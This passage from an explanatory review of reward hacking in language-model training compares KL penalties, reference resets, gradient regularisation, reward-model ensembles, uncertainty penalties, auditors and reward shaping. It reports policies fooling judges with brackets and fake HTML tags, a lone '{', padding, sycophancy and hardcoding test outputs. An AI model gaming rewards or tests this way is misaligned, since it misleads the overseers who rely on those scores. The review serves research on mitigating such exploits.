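To test this, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and deliberately made the reward heavy-tailed by raising scores to powers as high as 10. At the tenth power, a score of 2 becomes 1,024, while a score of 1 stays at 1. Higher-order penalties kept the proxy reward closer to a stronger reward model's scores than the KL penalty did. They describe the experiment as a stress test because common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

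### Moving the reference

A fixed reference model eventually limits useful learning as well as exploitation. One response is to reset the reference to the current policy periodically. In theory, this only weakens the penalty, because each round multiplies probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. Four rounds at $\beta = 0.2$ therefore lead to the same optimum as one round at $\beta = 0.05$.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that resets did more than that in practice. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label preferences and judge the results. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate against reference summaries was 62.2% with a fixed reference policy and 78.1% with resets. No fixed $\beta$ they tried did as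 well as resets. Resets raised the win rate by 8 points for a larger Pythia model and 16 for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did no better with resets (82.0% against 82.5%).

The timing of resets seems to matter. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the size of the gradient jumped. If training continued after the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses, so the next round began with a more reliable reward. Resetting too early would miss this benefit, so resets need many extra training steps.

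### Flat optima and accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues explain this by flatness. An optimum is flat if small changes to the policy's weights barely reduce the reward. Under their assumptions, an optimum that is flat in weights is also flat in responses, meaning that similar responses get similar proxy rewards. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, a sudden jump in the proxy must be an error. A policy at a flat optimum rarely produces pairs of responses with such jumps, so it avoids that kind of error.

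They make the last step precise with a lower bound on the reward model's extra Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\text{extra loss} \;\ge\; 2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P_{\text{sharp}}$$

Here $P_{\text{sharp}}$ is the share of pairs within distance $\delta$ of each other that differ by more than $K$ in proxy reward, and $L\delta$ is the most their true rewards can differ. If 10% of pairs differ by more than 3 points in proxy reward but by at most 0.5 in true reward, the extra loss is at least 0.02.

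The proof assumes a policy that outputs points in a continuous space with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model outputs words. It also assumes a measure of distance under which similar responses have similar quality. Ackermann and colleagues concede that this assumption is doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Flatness also doesn't protect against reward errors that vary smoothly. For example, if each extra sentence adds a little undeserved reward, long answers could form a broad, flat region of high scores.

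Gradient regularisation directly favours flat optima by subtracting a multiple of the squared size of the gradient from the objective. Computing the effect of this term exactly would take a lot of computation, so the researchers estimate it from the difference between the gradients at the current weights and at slightly shifted ones. In one setup, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

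Gradient regularisation achieved higher win rates than the KL penalty on AlpacaFarm's instructions, with a reward model trained on labels from GPT-4.1 nano. The margin was 1.6 percentage points for policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and 6.4 points (59.2% against 52.8%) for one with 3 billion. GPT-4.1 nano also judged the final policies, so its biases could have influenced both the reward model and the measured win rates. Over three repetitions of the whole pipeline at 1.5 billion parameters, gradient regularisation helped most when the reward model was weak, but resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model.

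The clearest results come from school mathematics, where the true accuracy is known. Qwen2.5 policies were trained with either a program that checked answers or a 1.5-billion-parameter AI judge that could see the correct answer.

| Restraint | Program, 0.5B policy | Program, 1.5B policy | AI judge, 0.5B policy | AI judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
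| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without any regularisation, the policy learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by writing many brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient grew as this happened. Gradient regularisation gave the best result in every column, but the smaller policy still scored 15 points lower than it did with the program.

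All these runs used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by response length or by the group's standard deviation. With one update per batch, it reduces to a plain policy gradient with the group average as a baseline. The argument about sharp rewards doesn't depend on using Dr. GRPO, so gradient regularisation may also help PPO. The critic's errors and clipping also affect PPO's gradient, though, so its size could be a less reliable sign of a sharp reward.

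### Why some reasoning models drop the penalty

Many recent reasoning models train with no KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, explains that a penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which a learned reward model is accurate, but a program that compares an answer with the answer key is just as accurate on unfamiliar text. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. *DAPO* (2025) adds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from the initial model.

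The penalty can keep the policy from moving far enough from the reference model to improve. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that began a second stage of training with $\beta = 0.001$. The penalty pulled the policy back until its KL divergence was close to zero, and its accuracy on competition problems stopped improving. The developers set $\beta$ to zero for their released models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's R1, lists several other projects that dropped the penalty with good results. It also lists two projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the penalty and improved substantially.

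A KL penalty can also help with problems other than reward errors. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training on spatial questions about videos easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a $\beta$ of just 0.0001 prevented this. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty stabilised training when responses came from outdated versions of the policy.

A KL penalty also preserves variety among correct answers. If every correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the probability of each correct answer by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same as in the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as selecting among many policies that would otherwise be equally good. Without the penalty, according to the theory in *How RL Reshapes LLM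 Reasoning* (2026), the policy collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most probable at the start.

The argument for dropping the penalty doesn't apply to learned rewards, because a reward model or AI judge can become less accurate as the policy changes. In the school-mathematics results, the KL penalty lowered both policies' accuracy when a program checked the answers and raised it when an AI judge did. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a policy trained against a fine-tuned verifier learned to fool it with a lone "{" or long stretches of meaningless text, and training collapsed. A run with a rule-based checker stayed stable.

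Even a correct checker can miss flaws it doesn't test for. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a program that grades final answers gives the same reward to sound reasoning and to a guess with an invented justification. Many training runs also mix several kinds of reward. *Olmo 3* (2025), which Ackermann and colleagues list among the models trained without a KL penalty, used two verifiers that scored general quality alongside its checks for mathematics and code. Scores from both verifiers rose while the policy drifted further from the reference model. A rising score from a learned verifier could reflect better answers, exploitation of the verifier, or both.

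## Can the reward model be made harder to exploit?

PPO can exploit only the errors in its reward, so one remedy is a better reward model. Researchers have combined several reward models, lowered scores that look unreliable, corrected the training labels and changed the reward while the policy trains. These methods help most with errors that differ from model to model. An error shared by all the labels and models remains unless someone supplies examples that reveal it.

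### Accuracy is only part of the target

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee useful training. The policy also needs the scores of its own responses to differ enough. They measure this with the reward variance for a prompt:

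$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two responses sampled from the policy.

Suppose a policy chooses between a good and a bad response with equal probability. One reward model scores the good response 1 point higher, and another scores it 0.01 higher. Both are perfectly accurate, but the second gives a gradient 100 times smaller. Razin and colleagues show that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this bound ten times larger. The bound holds for increases in both the proxy reward and the true reward.

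An inaccurate reward model can even train a policy faster than a more accurate one. For example, if a reward model scores the best of ten answers far above the rest but reverses the order of the other nine, it ranks only 9 of the 45 pairs correctly. Training on it still leads the policy to the best answer.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO and treated a strong public reward model as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's responses and responses from other models. They also made a second version of the gold reward by shrinking the gaps between its scores without changing the rankings. The table shows three of the proxies and both versions of the gold reward, with scores normalised to the same scale.

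| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. But with longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on proxies, and it could fall. High variance speeds up learning, including of exploits. In a test of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward but not in gold reward, because it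 was inaccurate.

The main experiments used RLOO and some others used GRPO, so the size of the effect in PPO is uncertain. PPO usually rescales advantages, which would cancel a uniform compression of the scores, but this wouldn't help a prompt whose responses score nearly the same while other prompts in the batch have large score gaps. Before a PPO run, developers should check both the reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores on responses from the policy they plan to train.

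### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a response that fools one of them may not fool the others. An ensemble scores each response with several models and combines the results. Suppose three models score three responses to the same prompt:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
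| Exploit of the first model | 6.0, 0.9, 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | −0.57 |
| Exploit of a shared bias | 3.0, 2.8, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

The mean still ranks the first exploit above the good answer, because one very high score outweighs two low ones. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank that exploit last. None of the three rules detects the second exploit, because the models give it similar scores.

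Averaging also reduces ordinary errors, but only as far as the models are independent. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the mean of $k$ models has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%.

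*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared the three rules in 2023, using PPO, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and five 44-million-parameter reward models. With 25% of the labels flipped and no KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it and barely lowered the gold reward. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. Four or five models gave most of the benefit, and ensembles still helped when each reward model was almost as large as the policy.

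When PPO optimised the mean of the five reward models, the variance among them grew about 2.5 times, but with the variance penalty it grew only about 20%. PPO was evidently finding responses that some of the models overrated. However, the setting suited ensembles, because the errors came from randomly flipped labels and from small models approximating a consistent gold model in different ways.

### When every model makes the same mistake

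Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more cautious conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. On ordinary test pairs, the 25 models of each size had almost the same accuracy. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

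Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n selection on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single 3-billion-parameter model made the selection, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% with a pretraining ensemble. In PPO, when weaker KL penalties let the policy move far from the reference model, the larger model's scores fell most clearly for single reward models, but also for many fine-tuning ensembles. For pretraining ensembles, they fell only with the smallest reward models. A separate AI judge that wasn't trained on the same preferences detected more reward hacking, so the larger reward model probably shared some of the smaller models' errors.

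Several exploits persisted with every ensemble. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses used a list, compared with about 50% of responses after PPO. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original posts. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and omitted numbers, leaving fewer details that could be wrong.

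The models agreed on these exploits because they had learned from the same comparisons and extended the same patterns to unfamiliar responses. Their agreement on an unfamiliar response is therefore weak evidence that its score is right. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as more models with a shared bias are added to an ensemble, the trained policy converges to the one that is optimal for their biased average reward.

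Taking the minimum across reward models also requires their scores to be comparable, but Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between a model's scores for responses to the same prompt. If one of two models happens to score every response to a prompt 5 points higher, the minimum will nearly always come from the other model. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the scores for the two responses in each training pair towards zero.

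Scoring with five full reward models takes about five times as much computation as scoring with one, and pretraining five models from scratch takes far more. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computation by attaching several output layers to one shared language model, and takes the minimum of their scores. The output layers are probably less diverse than separate models would be, since they all use the same internal representation.

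### Lowering uncertain scores

A reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty, so that PPO optimises

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, u(x,y)$$

where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), which introduced AdvPO, aims to get this estimate from a single trained reward model, without the memory and computation of an ensemble. AdvPO uses the model's internal representation of a response and trains the policy against a pessimistic reward. Eisenstein and colleagues object that this approach accounts for the limited number of comparisons but not for flaws in the representation itself. If the representation hardly distinguishes a padded answer from an informative one, the padded answer won't look uncertain.

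In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM), Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead have the reward model output a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each score. Training maximises the probability of the observed choices, averaged over both scores' distributions. If the means differ by 2 points, the model predicts an 88% preference when the scores are certain, but only about 72% when the difference between them has a standard deviation of 3. PURM can therefore fit inconsistent labels by increasing the standard deviations.

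PURM then defines uncertainty as the average overlap between a response's score distribution and those of other responses. For two distributions with the same standard deviation $s$, the overlap is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{8s^2}\right)$$

The overlap is 0.88 if the means are one standard deviation apart and 0.14 if they are four apart. This measure can miss exploits, because a response that wrongly scores 10, when others score around 0 with standard deviations of 1, overlaps with almost nothing and so counts as certain. The penalty also can't exceed $\lambda$, however large the undeserved reward, because the overlap can't exceed 1.

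PURM delayed reward hacking in a PPO test with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a 3-billion-parameter policy. Sun and colleagues trained the proxy reward model on half of their preference data and a second reward model on the other half to stand in for the true reward. The second model's scores began to fall at around step 1,500 with an ordinary proxy, slightly later with an ensemble of five, and at around step 3,000 with PURM, where they also reached a higher peak. PURM needs only one extra output and a comparison with up to 10,000 earlier responses.

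The second reward model learned from the same kinds of labels, so the test can't reveal a bias common to both halves. Another of the paper's experiments shows that PURM becomes confident in the wrong preference when most labels are wrong in the same direction. Its uncertainty rose as the researchers reversed more training labels, peaked when about half were reversed, and then fell.

### Discarding irrelevant features

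InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts an information bottleneck in the reward model, like the one VRPO later added to the critic. In its basic form, a bottleneck maximises

$$I(Z;\text{preference}) - \alpha\, I(Z;\text{response})$$

where $Z$ is the compressed representation from which the model computes the score, $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the compression. The reward model therefore tends to drop details that don't help to predict labellers' choices. If labellers favour long answers, however, length does help to predict their choices, and the bottleneck has no reason to remove it.

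Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, included InfoRM in a PPO comparison using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy. InfoRM cut the rate of sycophancy on questions where the user disagreed with a correct answer from 67.6% to 43.7%. The policy's helpfulness score fell from 79.2 to 65.2, so its compression may have removed useful information. The bottleneck adds little computation, but developers have to tune its strength.

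### Learning from a few clean labels

Collaborative reward modelling filters out suspicious pairs using only the noisy labels. CleanRM, by Pan and colleagues, instead uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how often each kind of response is mislabelled. It works with good-or-bad ratings of single responses, such as thumbs-up clicks.

A small network predicts two error rates for each response, $\mu$ (the chance that a good response gets a bad label) and $\nu$ (the chance that a bad response gets a good one). Correcting the observed labels for these rates gives an estimate of the true labels. Training adjusts the network until the estimated labels resemble the trusted labels of similar responses. The mismatch is measured with optimal transport, which matches one set of examples to another with the smallest total difference between them.

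The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. If $\ell_1$ is the loss for predicting a good label and $\ell_0$ the loss for predicting a bad one, a response labelled good costs

$$\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

and the formula for a bad label is the mirror image. Suppose labellers mark good responses as bad 40% of the time and never make the opposite mistake. A good label then costs $(\ell_1 - 0.4\,\ell_0)/0.6$ and a bad label costs $\ell_0$. For a truly good response, the average is $0.6 \times (\ell_1 - 0.4\,\ell_0)/0.6 + 0.4\,\ell_0 = \ell_1$, exactly the loss with a correct label. The correction makes training noisier, though, because it divides by $1-\mu-\nu$. If the two error rates add up to 0.8, it magnifies the loss fivefold.

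Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the labels clean in three datasets and corrupted the rest at rates that varied between responses. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their reward model explained 80% of the variation in clean test labels, compared with 65% for ordinary training and 77% for the best competing method. It explained only 69% when they used one error rate for every response, so most of the gain over ordinary training came from estimating a separate rate for each response. On UltraFeedback, the benefit of extra clean labels levelled off at about 3% of the training data.

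CleanRM also produced safer policies. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 with CleanRM and 0.665 with ordinary training. These runs used GRPO, but a reward model with fewer errors should help PPO too. It is less certain that real errors are as predictable as the simulated ones, which the researchers generated from another reward model's predictions. The method also treats the trusted labels as correct, so it will preserve any bias that the experts share with ordinary labellers.

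### Editing the reward head

Experts can sometimes describe an exploit but lack enough data to retrain the reward model. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) removes such exploits by editing only the model's last layer, the reward head. This layer computes the score as $r = w^\top h$, where $h$ is the model's internal representation of the response and $w$ is a list of weights.

HARVE starts with pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers an exploitative response to a good one. For each kind of exploit, it averages the difference between the two representations to find a direction associated with the mistake. It then subtracts the part of $w$ that lies along these directions:

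$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

where $P$ projects onto the space spanned by the directions. Suppose $w = (0.8, 1)$, the exploit's direction is the first coordinate, and an exploitative response differs from a good one by $(2, -1)$. The original head prefers the exploit by $0.8 \times 2 - 1 = 0.6$ points. With $\alpha = 1$, the first weight becomes zero and the good response wins by 1 point. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the first weight becomes −0.4 and it wins by 1.8.

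Liu and colleagues tested eight reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of exploit, including fake authority, missing steps in legal reasoning and the removal of necessary caveats. Before editing, the models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of the pairs. Larger models were not always more robust, as the 20-billion-parameter model scored 80% and one with 3 billion scored 83%. Another 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good response in only 21% of the pairs that tested for missing caveats.

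On the three or four kinds of professional exploit that each model handled worst, the models averaged 62% before editing, 70% after the better of two fine-tuning methods and 86% after HARVE, according to the results table. (The paper's text reports a slightly smaller gain for HARVE, 21 points.) The edit needs no training and doesn't slow down scoring. It used examples from a pool of fewer than 160 pairs, although two lawyers had to help write the professional material.

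The edit had side effects. On the kinds of exploit it didn't target, five models improved and three got worse by 0.4 to 1.9 points. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, one model's accuracy rose from 32% to 64% on hard chat questions but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics. The chosen values of $\alpha$ were all above 1, so the edited heads penalised the exploits' directions instead of ignoring them. This could lower the scores of good answers that share a feature with an exploit, such as a confident tone.

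Nobody has yet trained a policy on a HARVE-edited reward model. PPO could still lead to exploits along any direction that the edit left unchanged, so results on fixed pairs probably overstate how well the edit protects against reward hacking.

### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

Repeated rounds of fresh labels help a reward model keep up with the policy, but they are slow and expensive to collect. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to update the reward model at every step without new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's internal representation of each response, on the theory that this contains information about the response's quality and how the policy has changed.

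After each policy update, R2M trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring response to a prompt over the lowest-scoring one. An extra loss widens the gaps between scores, because responses tend to become more alike late in training. R2M updates only the reward head and a module that reads the policy's representation, which takes much less compute than retraining the whole reward model.

R2M raised the length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark graded by an AI judge, from 28.4% to 34.5% with RLOO and from 29.5% to 35.6% with GRPO. The policy's answers also became shorter, which is evidence that it didn't just exploit length. Updating the reward head without the policy's representation reached only 31.0% with RLOO, so the representation seems to contribute to the gain. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose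 from 72.3% to 78.6%.

The updates are risky because the reward model supplies its own labels. If it gives an exploit the highest score in a group, the next update trains it to score the exploit even higher relative to the rest. The policy's representation might correct some of these mistakes, but this isn't guaranteed, and the experiments didn't test it by planting a known flaw. Huang and colleagues also didn't test PPO, where the policy's representation is just as available but the critic would have to predict a reward that keeps changing.

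### Training an auditor against a hacker

Beigi and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and train a second network, the auditor, to detect undeserved high scores. Their method, adversarial reward auditing (ARA), first uses PPO to train a "hacker" policy to earn high scores while avoiding detection, as the auditor learns to detect the hacker's responses from the reward model's internal representation. Debate also trains an opponent, but that opponent disputes the policy's answers before an AI judge.

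Some of the hacker's high-scoring responses are not exploits, so the auditor needs a way to choose examples. ARA looks for responses that outscore the one labellers preferred but differ from the rejected one in an unusual direction inside the reward model. This method could also select responses that are better in a new way, and the researchers acknowledge that it may miss exploits that resemble what labellers usually prefer.

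In the main PPO run, the auditor's estimate $A$ of the probability that a response is genuine scales down the reward:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 2$, a response with $A = 0.9$ keeps 81% of its reward and one with $A = 0.2$ keeps 4%. The formula requires positive scores because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Code gaming means passing visible tests by a trick, such as writing the expected outputs into the program.

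| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length (tokens) | Code gaming | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
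| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ARA kept nearly all of PPO's gain in helpfulness while removing most of the increase in sycophancy. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's responses helped less, so the new data alone doesn't explain ARA's benefit. Even with ARA, the policy gamed the code tests in 18.4% of cases, almost five times as often as before PPO.

The auditor's protection also depends on which exploits the hacker found before the main run. Auditors trained on sycophancy or length scored only 0.58 and 0.55 at detecting code gaming, where 0.5 is chance, while one trained on code gaming scored 0.84. The full procedure took about 72 hours on eight GPUs. It requires access to the reward model's internals and some independent check that the auditor's examples of good responses are good. The auditor is also frozen once the main run starts. Beigi and colleagues argue that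 training against a hacker that actively searches for exploits prepares the auditor for an ordinary policy, but a long PPO run could still find an exploit that the hacker missed.

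## Can policy training be made to tolerate a faulty reward?

Developers often can't improve a reward model, because someone else trained it or they have no more labels, but they can still change how PPO uses its scores. They can use noise-resistant critics, gradient regularisation or, if they have an estimate of the uncertainty, uncertainty penalties. Other methods choose which responses to train on, limit the effect of high scores, or give less weight to scores that look fragile. None of these methods adds new information about response quality, so each depends on a guess about where the reward model goes wrong.

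### Training on the best and worst responses

In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that reward models are least reliable at middling scores. They sampled ten answers to each of 164 Python problems, grouped them by score and measured the share in each group that were correct. Over ten repetitions, this share stayed almost the same at high and low scores but varied more in the middle. The same pattern appeared in two other sets of programming problems and two of school mathematics.

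Chance alone would produce some of this pattern. In groups of 100 answers, the share of correct ones typically varies by about 5 points between samples if half are right, but by only 2 points if 95% are right. Even a perfectly calibrated reward model would therefore look less consistent where about half the answers are right.

A better reason to favour extreme scores is that the sign of the advantage determines whether PPO reinforces a response. Suppose true quality and reward error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best of eight responses scores about 2 points above the average, and its true quality has a 92% chance of being above average too. For a response that scores only 0.2 points above the average, the chance is 56%, so PPO would reinforce a below-average response almost half the time.

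The resulting method, PF-PPO, samples several responses to each prompt, ranks them by score and passes only some to PPO. One version trains only on the best response, another on the best and worst equally often, and a third on the best half the time and a random other response the rest.

To choose between versions, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the rewards predicted the true scores in a linear fit ($R^2$). They calculated $R^2$ from group averages, which hide most of the variation between responses, so all the values are higher than they would be for individual responses.

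| Policy that wrote the responses | No filter | Best only | Best and random | Best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.886 | 0.454 | 0.922 | 0.952 |
| Midway through PPO | 0.907 | 0.389 | 0.935 | 0.956 |
| After PPO | 0.876 | 0.431 | 0.916 | 0.946 |

$R^2$ depends on how far apart the rewards are, so these figures don't show that the reward model is more accurate at the extremes. Suppose the errors always have a variance of 0.25. If the rewards have a variance of 1, $R^2$ is 0.80. It rises to 0.92 if a filter keeps the extremes and raises that variance to 3, and falls to 0.29 if a filter keeps only the top responses and lowers it to 0.1. The low values for the best-only filter may just mean that the remaining responses had similar scores.

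### What filtering gained

The programming tests used a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| Ordinary PPO | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO on all sampled responses | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| PF-PPO, best only | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
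| PF-PPO, best and random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| PF-PPO, best and worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

Training on only the best responses removed most of PPO's benefit. If the critic trains only on top-scoring responses, it learns to predict top scores, and the advantages shrink towards zero. PPO also gets no examples of what to avoid.

The fairest baseline is PPO on all the sampled responses, because it also compares several answers to the same problem. Against that baseline, the best-and-random filter solved about four more of HumanEval's 164 problems and five more of the 160 LeetCode problems. The team reported each method's best score across five epochs on each benchmark, which makes small differences less reliable. The 7.9% gain on HumanEval in the abstract is a relative improvement over Magicoder, an older model.

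In mathematics, the best-and-random filter raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model's accuracy on Ape210K, a set of Chinese school problems, from 84.1% to 86.2%. But it also raised accuracy from 82.1% to 83.8% when a program checked the answers instead of a reward model. That setup had no reward model errors to remove, so part of the benefit must come from something else. The filter was compared with ordinary PPO, which samples fewer responses per problem, and this difference may explain much of the gain.

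In a broader test with another model, Doubao-25k, PF-PPO scored 1.0 to 2.3 points higher than ordinary PPO on six of eight kinds of task, but 0.2 points lower on 3,933 programming problems.

### Do the highest scores stay reliable?

PF-PPO would make reward hacking worse if the highest-scoring responses were exploits. Suppose 1% of responses use a trick that earns the top score. With eight responses per prompt, 7.7% of groups contain at least one response that uses the trick. The filter takes half of its training examples from the top of each group, so 3.9% of the training examples use the trick, almost four times the share before filtering.

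The $R^2$ for the best and worst responses was still 0.946 at the end of PPO, which suggests that this didn't happen in the programming runs. But those runs were short, and code usually has to be mostly right to get a high score from a reward model. One wrong answer that still scored highly combined two correct approaches in an incompatible way, a mistake that the researchers say even GPT-4 could hardly detect.

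In one study of chat training, the highest reward scores became the least reliable, the opposite of what PF-PPO assumes. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared a reward model's predictions with the judgments of DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The predicted probability that the policy's answer would beat the reference model's answer matched the actual win rate well until it passed about 0.8, when the win rate dropped suddenly.

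### Bounding the reward

Fu and colleagues therefore limit what a high score can earn. Their method, preference as reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a reference response from the policy's score and passes the difference through the sigmoid function:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

PAR's reward is the probability, under the Bradley-Terry model, that a labeller would prefer the policy's response to a reference response. When there are several reference responses, PAR averages this probability over them.

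Suppose the reference response scores 1, and the policy writes three ordinary responses and an exploit. For simplicity, each response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the four.

| Response | Score | Advantage | PAR reward | Advantage with PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | −5.5 | 0.50 | −0.28 |
| Good | 2 | −4.5 | 0.73 | −0.05 |
| Very good | 3 | −3.5 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
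| Exploit | 20 | +13.5 | 1.00 | +0.22 |

With the original scores, one extreme error makes PPO suppress all three honest responses. With PAR, PPO reinforces the very good answer as well as the exploit. The exploit still has the largest advantage, because the sigmoid never changes the order of the scores. But its lead over the very good answer shrinks from 17 points to 0.12, a factor of more than 140, while the gap between the average and the good answer shrinks only about fourfold. The KL penalty is therefore much more likely to outweigh the exploit's lead. If the exploit has a reference probability of one in a million, the penalty strength below which it makes up more than half of the best policy's output falls from about 1.2 to 0.009.

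Centring matters because the sigmoid is steepest at zero. If a reward model scored every response to a prompt around 8, an uncentred sigmoid would map all the scores to nearly 1, leaving almost no difference in reward for PPO to learn from. In the experiments, uncentred versions did worse, and one reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten.

The main test used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, for one epoch on about 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows length-controlled win rates against the supervised fine-tuned model on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

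| Method | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipping scores around their running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

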